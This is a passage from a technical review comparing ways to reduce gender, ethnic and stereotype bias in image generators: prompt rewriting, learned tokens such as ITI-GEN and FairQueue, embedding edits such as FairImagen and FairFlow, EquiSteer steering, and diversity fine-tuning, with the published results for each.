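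Many attempts to reduce demographic skew rely on a language model to rewrite the prompt, the step that added the koala. A provider that checks only whether the revised prompts name a fair mix of people would miss such stereotypes. Target-based prompting gives the language model less opportunity to add them, because a phrase like "a doctor who is Asian" adds only the group. Peinl's method and ChatGPT's rewriting for DALL·E 3 carry more risk because they produce whole scenes.

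Prompt revision can sometimes be turned off. Urman and colleagues write that users typically can't disable it, and Microsoft confirms that its customers couldn't for DALL·E 3. But Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows that developers can turn off Imagen's rewriter with a single setting. The rewriter is on by default for the version of Imagen 4 in the audit, and Google Cloud warns that disabling it may reduce image quality and how closely images match their prompts. Disabling it would also remove any wording the rewriter adds to vary the people shown.

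A better instruction might keep the benefits of rewriting without the clichés, but none of these studies tested one. It would need careful wording, because even a revised prompt that asked for football players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context" produced a picture of traditional clothes that were impractical for football, as Alsudais found.

Alignment scores, which can favour stereotyped pictures of jobs, could also steer developers towards stereotyped clothing. When the prompt named a country, CLIP and two other scoring models gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing, which the prompts hadn't requested. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, two of the three gave higher average scores to pictures without traditional clothing.

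Neither of the audit's scores measures the gender or ethnicity of the people shown, so the central question about demographic skew remains open. The rewriting does seem to affect ethnicity, since six of DALL·E 3's ten most distinctive words for mainland China name ethnic groups, including Han, Uighur and Tibetan. The flattening score treats "Tibetan" the same as "dragon", so a rewriter that deliberately varied people's ethnicity to suit the country could be scored as more stereotyped.

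Urman and colleagues point out that the same experiment would work for gender and occupations. Imagen 4 would suit it well because a developer could send "a nurse in Egypt" with the prompt rewriter on and then off, and count the men, the women and the images containing pyramids in each set.

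## Learned tokens and edited encodings in place of attribute words

Attribute modifiers work only when the generator follows them, and a language model that adds them to a prompt may also add clichés. Some researchers therefore keep the user's words and instead change the encoded prompt, the image-generating network, or the model's training. These methods can make a set of images much more balanced. For gender, though, ordinary attribute words often work as well or better, even in some of the papers that propose replacing them.

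### How ITI-GEN learns from photographs

In *ITI-GEN* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues argued that example pictures can convey some attributes better than words can. Their main example is eyeglasses. When Stable Diffusion drew "a headshot of a person", about 92% of the people had no glasses. When prompts asked for people with and without glasses, 88% of the people wore them, probably because generators handle "without" badly. If half the prompts asked for no glasses, at least three-quarters of those prompts produced people wearing them.

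ITI-GEN replaces such words with learned tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in the form the text encoder reads, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a list of 768 numbers. A learned token is also a list of 768 numbers, but it matches no word. For glasses, the method works like this:

1. The developer collects 25 pictures of people with glasses and 25 of people without.
2. CLIP turns each picture into numbers. The software averages each set and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a direction from "without" to "with".
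3. The software adds three blank tokens to the end of "a headshot of a person", with a separate trio for each category.
4. It adjusts the tokens until the difference between the two encoded prompts points the same way as the difference between the two sets of pictures.
5. For each new image, it picks a category with equal odds and sends the generator the prompt with that category's tokens.

The fourth step reduces two penalties:

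direction penalty = 1 − cos(difference between picture sets, difference between prompts)

drift penalty = max(0, 0.8 − cos(new prompt, original prompt))

Cosine similarity (cos) equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The drift penalty keeps the new prompt close in meaning to the original.

The software combines attributes by adding their tokens, so the tokens for "woman" and "dark skin" produce a dark-skinned woman. It needs example pictures for each attribute but not for every combination. Learning one attribute takes about five minutes on one graphics card. The tokens also work with other prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor".

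Zhang and colleagues measured balance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, for two categories, is 0 when the pictures are evenly split and 0.69 when they all fall into the same category. For each single attribute, they made 200 pictures from each of five prompts.

| Attribute | Plain prompt | ENTIGEN phrase | Attribute words | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.343 | 0.143 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
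| Young or old | 0.578 | 0.423 | 0.027 | under 0.001 |
| Pale skin or not | 0.308 | 0.644 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.371 | under 0.001 |
| Moustache or not | 0.111 | 0.693 | 0.241 | under 0.001 |
| Smile or not | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Gender, age, glasses and smile together | 1.406 | 1.311 | 0.476 | 0.094 |

Attribute words already gave an almost even split for gender, pale skin and smiles. The learned tokens helped most with glasses and moustaches, where one of the two prompts has to describe something missing, and with combinations that included glasses. These results support using pictures for attributes that are hard to put into words, but they don't show that words fail in general. The skin test in the table only distinguished pale skin from not pale, so it shows little about the full range of skin tones.

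### Dogs and distorted faces

Zhang and colleagues also reported better image quality, with the FID falling from 67.4 to 60.4 (lower is better) when they used tokens learned from celebrity photographs. But the FID compares whole sets of images, so more varied faces could improve it even if some images were worse.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *FairQueue*, looked at the individual pictures and found that a moderate number had gone wrong. Some showed a dog, a vague cartoon or several distorted faces. They also found that plain words gave better balance, quality and alignment than the learned tokens for smiling and high cheekbones, two attributes for which the words work about 98% of the time.

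The example pictures probably caused the distortion. People who smile in photographs may also differ from the others in pose, hair and accessories, and the learned tokens can encode these differences too. To find out when the distortion occurs, Teo and colleagues switched prompts partway through denoising. Pictures that began with the learned tokens stayed distorted even after a switch to plain words, while those that began with plain words came out well after a switch to the tokens.

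FairQueue therefore uses the plain prompt for the first fifth of the steps, while the overall layout forms, and then adds the tokens and strengthens their effect. This raised the alignment score for high cheekbones from 0.595 to 0.685 and almost eliminated the imbalance. For gender, where ITI-GEN was already well balanced, FairQueue improved alignment only slightly.

### FairImagen removes group information and adds some back

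Fu and colleagues edit the encoded prompt directly. Their method, FairImagen, starts with example prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer". It compares the average encodings of the groups to find the directions that separate them. It then looks for a simplified version of the encoding, described by a matrix P, that minimises

−(variation kept) + λ × (group differences kept)

where λ sets how heavily group differences count. Multiplying an encoded prompt by PPᵀ removes most of the information that separates the groups and keeps most of the rest.

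Removal alone makes people look too neutral. For example, a firefighter drawn this way was a clean-shaven man with few distinctive features. FairImagen therefore adds a random amount of group information back:

final encoding = neutral encoding + ε × δ × group direction

The software draws δ from the amounts it found in the example prompts, and ε sets the overall strength. In one comparison, the gender balance score was 0.455 with noise along the group directions but only 0.167 with noise in no particular direction. FairImagen thus depends on pushing each picture towards some group, much as an attribute modifier does.

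Fu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations. Their balance score is 1 when the groups have equal shares and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. The alignment and image quality figures in the table come from the gender test.

| Method | Gender balance | Race balance | Alignment | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Request to avoid bias | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
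| Attribute modifiers | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.766 | 0.586 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.769 | 0.528 |
| FairQueue | 0.197 | 0.118 | 0.809 | 0.621 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.771 | 0.541 |

With two genders, the score is twice the share of the less common one. FairImagen raised that share from about 8% to 28%, and attribute modifiers raised it to 37% with better image quality. Fu and colleagues treat the modifiers as an upper limit rather than a competing method, because someone has to write a prompt for each image by hand. That objection is weaker now that target-based prompting writes and allocates such prompts automatically.

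FairImagen did better than attribute modifiers on age, scoring 0.412 compared with 0.210. It also largely avoided the problem of adding women to pictures of the Pope, which attribute modifiers had done.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got weaker results from FairImagen in *FairFlow*. They used the same balance score on Stable Diffusion 3, also with 100 occupations, and found that FairImagen raised gender balance only from 0.113 to 0.173. They were comparing it with their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but the difference in results is too large to ignore.

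Chen and colleagues also offer a reason why editing the encoding may not be enough. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text and image encodings influence each other throughout image generation. When they tracked prompts that named no group, the text encodings soon drifted towards those of the stereotyped version. Their method, FairFlow, intervenes at a few network layers during the early steps, and raised gender balance to 0.597 with little loss of quality.

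The edit strength needed also varies by occupation. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) added a "female" direction to the encoding of "carpenter" in FLUX.1-dev, and the pictures changed to women at a strength of about 0.75. Changing nurses to men took a strength of about 1.5. Above 3, the people stopped looking like carpenters or nurses. The "male" and "female" directions were also positively correlated, so they are not opposites.

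### EquiSteer decides when to intervene

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) works on cross-attention, the part of the network where the prompt's words affect each area of the picture. For gender, it first runs 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a boy on a beach" and "a girl on a beach", and calculates a steering vector for each gender from the differences in the network's internal values.

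When a user's prompt arrives, EquiSteer checks once, at the first step, how strongly the network's numbers point towards either gender. The threshold is halfway between the average for prompts that name a gender and the average for prompts that don't. Above it, the software leaves the picture alone. Below it, the software picks a gender with equal odds and applies

new numbers = old numbers − part along the gender directions + α × chosen steering vector

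It sets α to the strength that prompts such as "a male doctor" normally produce. Subtracting the old gender signal first helps to avoid mixing it with the new one.

The parity gap is how far a group's share is from an equal share, averaged here over eight jobs. CMMD measures image quality, and lower scores are better.

| Generator | Gender gap | Alignment | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 → 0.051 | 26.42 → 26.63 | 0.532 → 0.519 |
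| SDXL | 0.381 → 0.075 | 26.51 → 26.75 | 0.794 → 0.796 |
| SANA | 0.473 → 0.097 | 26.93 → 26.77 | 0.890 → 0.905 |

The headline figure, a reduction of up to 87%, comes from the first row. On that model, the share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%. Quality and alignment hardly changed, but Gaintseva and colleagues measured them on 30,000 everyday captions, many of which don't mention a person of unstated gender, so those scores are weak evidence of how good the corrected images of nurses looked.

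Without the check at the start, prompts that asked for a man produced one only about 73% of the time, judging by the published scores, because the software sometimes steered them towards women. Adding the check raised the success rate to more than 99% for prompts specifying either gender.

That success rate also suggests a simpler method, which is to send the ordinary model "male" and "female" prompts in equal numbers. EquiSteer leaves most of these prompts to the ordinary model, so that model must already draw the requested gender almost every time for these eight jobs. The simpler method should therefore leave a gap below 0.01, smaller than EquiSteer's 0.051. Gaintseva and colleagues did not include it in their main comparison.

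EquiSteer also reduced the race gap from 0.172 to 0.042 on SDXL, and the body type gap from 0.317 to 0.220. It did less well on a wider range of occupations. On SDXL with FairImagen's occupations, EquiSteer left an average gender gap of 0.180, though FairImagen left 0.382.

The check applies to the whole picture, which causes problems when a prompt specifies the gender of one person but not another. In "a male doctor and a nurse", the word "male" could turn off the correction for the nurse. The check may also miss context. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify a race, so a version of EquiSteer that balances race could repeat Gemini's mistake.

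### Diversity fine-tuning

Developers can also use attribute modifiers during training, before users write any prompts. For *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the video company Runway combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with genders, age groups, clothing and locations. GPT-3.5 expanded the combinations into about 89,000 detailed prompts, and SDXL generated an image for each. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on these images.

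They tried captions with and without words for ethnicity and gender, then tested the models on 340 prompts that mentioned neither.

| Model | Women (%) | Light skin (%) | Medium skin (%) | Dark skin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31 | 81 | 2 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, attribute words in captions | 47 | 57 | 12 | 32 |
| Fine-tuned, no attribute words | 61 | 61 | 21 | 18 |
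| SDXL, original | 32 | 91 | 1 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, attribute words in captions | 31 | 85 | 2 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned, no attribute words | 38 | 74 | 14 | 12 |

Runway's summary reports improvements of 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. The first figure is the rise in the ratio of dark- to light-skinned people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images, from 0.22 to 0.55. SDXL improved much less, and its gender mix improved only when the captions left out the attribute words. This fits the idea of the unmarked default. A model trained on pictures of women captioned "a female doctor" may learn to draw a woman when the prompt includes "female", whereas the caption "a doctor" teaches it that a doctor can be a woman. However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed with both kinds of caption, and Esposito and colleagues do not explain the difference.

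The balance of the training pictures mattered more than their number. With about 35,600 pictures spread evenly over three skin tones, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin. With 11,900 pictures of dark-skinned people only, 81% of the results showed dark skin. These figures are rough because the software that labelled skin tone agreed with human labels only 63.4% of the time.

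Fine-tuning did not seem to harm the images. People preferred the faces from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 64.1% of paired comparisons, and its alignment score fell only slightly, from 0.2573 to 0.2543. But the fine-tuned model can inherit faults from the model that generated its training images. The template's only clothing options were also "work clothes" and "ethnic clothes", which could lead a model to show people in stereotypical clothes.

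### Words or changes inside the model?

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What the user can see | Known or likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute modifiers | A text box | Writing a prompt for each group | The added words, if the provider shows them | Other traits and objects change |
| ITI-GEN | The text encoder's input | Example pictures and about five minutes per attribute | Nothing readable | Distorted pictures, changed clothing |
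| FairImagen | The encoded prompt | About 3.2 extra seconds on Stable Diffusion 3 | Nothing | Changed backgrounds and style |
| EquiSteer | The drawing network | Setting it up for each model and attribute | Nothing | One named attribute can switch it off for everyone |
| Diversity fine-tuning | The model itself | Tens of thousands of pictures and further training | Nothing | Faults copied from the training pictures |

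Anyone who uses a closed commercial generator has only the first option. Smith and colleagues argue that deeper methods address root causes but require too much computation. That may be true of retraining a large model, but ITI-GEN takes five minutes and EquiSteer's vectors can be reused, so both need little computation. Access to the model is a bigger obstacle for these two methods. The generator's design can also be an obstacle, because EquiSteer relies on a separate cross-attention stage that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX don't have.

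Methods that work inside the model can also leak attributes. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows two earlier methods of this kind changing the house behind a "successful man" along with his race. The paper's alternative changes the man without changing the house.

Smith and colleagues also note that these corrections have no standard benchmark, so each team picks its own jobs, models and measures. The results for FairImagen show how much those choices can matter. Until someone compares evenly allotted attribute words with the newest methods on the same generator, a provider has little reason to stop using words to correct gender skew. The case for deeper methods is stronger for age, glasses and other attributes that words control poorly.

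Changes inside the model are also harder for outsiders to discover. FairImagen and EquiSteer add no words to the prompt that could appear on a sign in an image, as the words added by DALL·E 2 seemed to. A field such as "revised_prompt" would show only what the user had typed.
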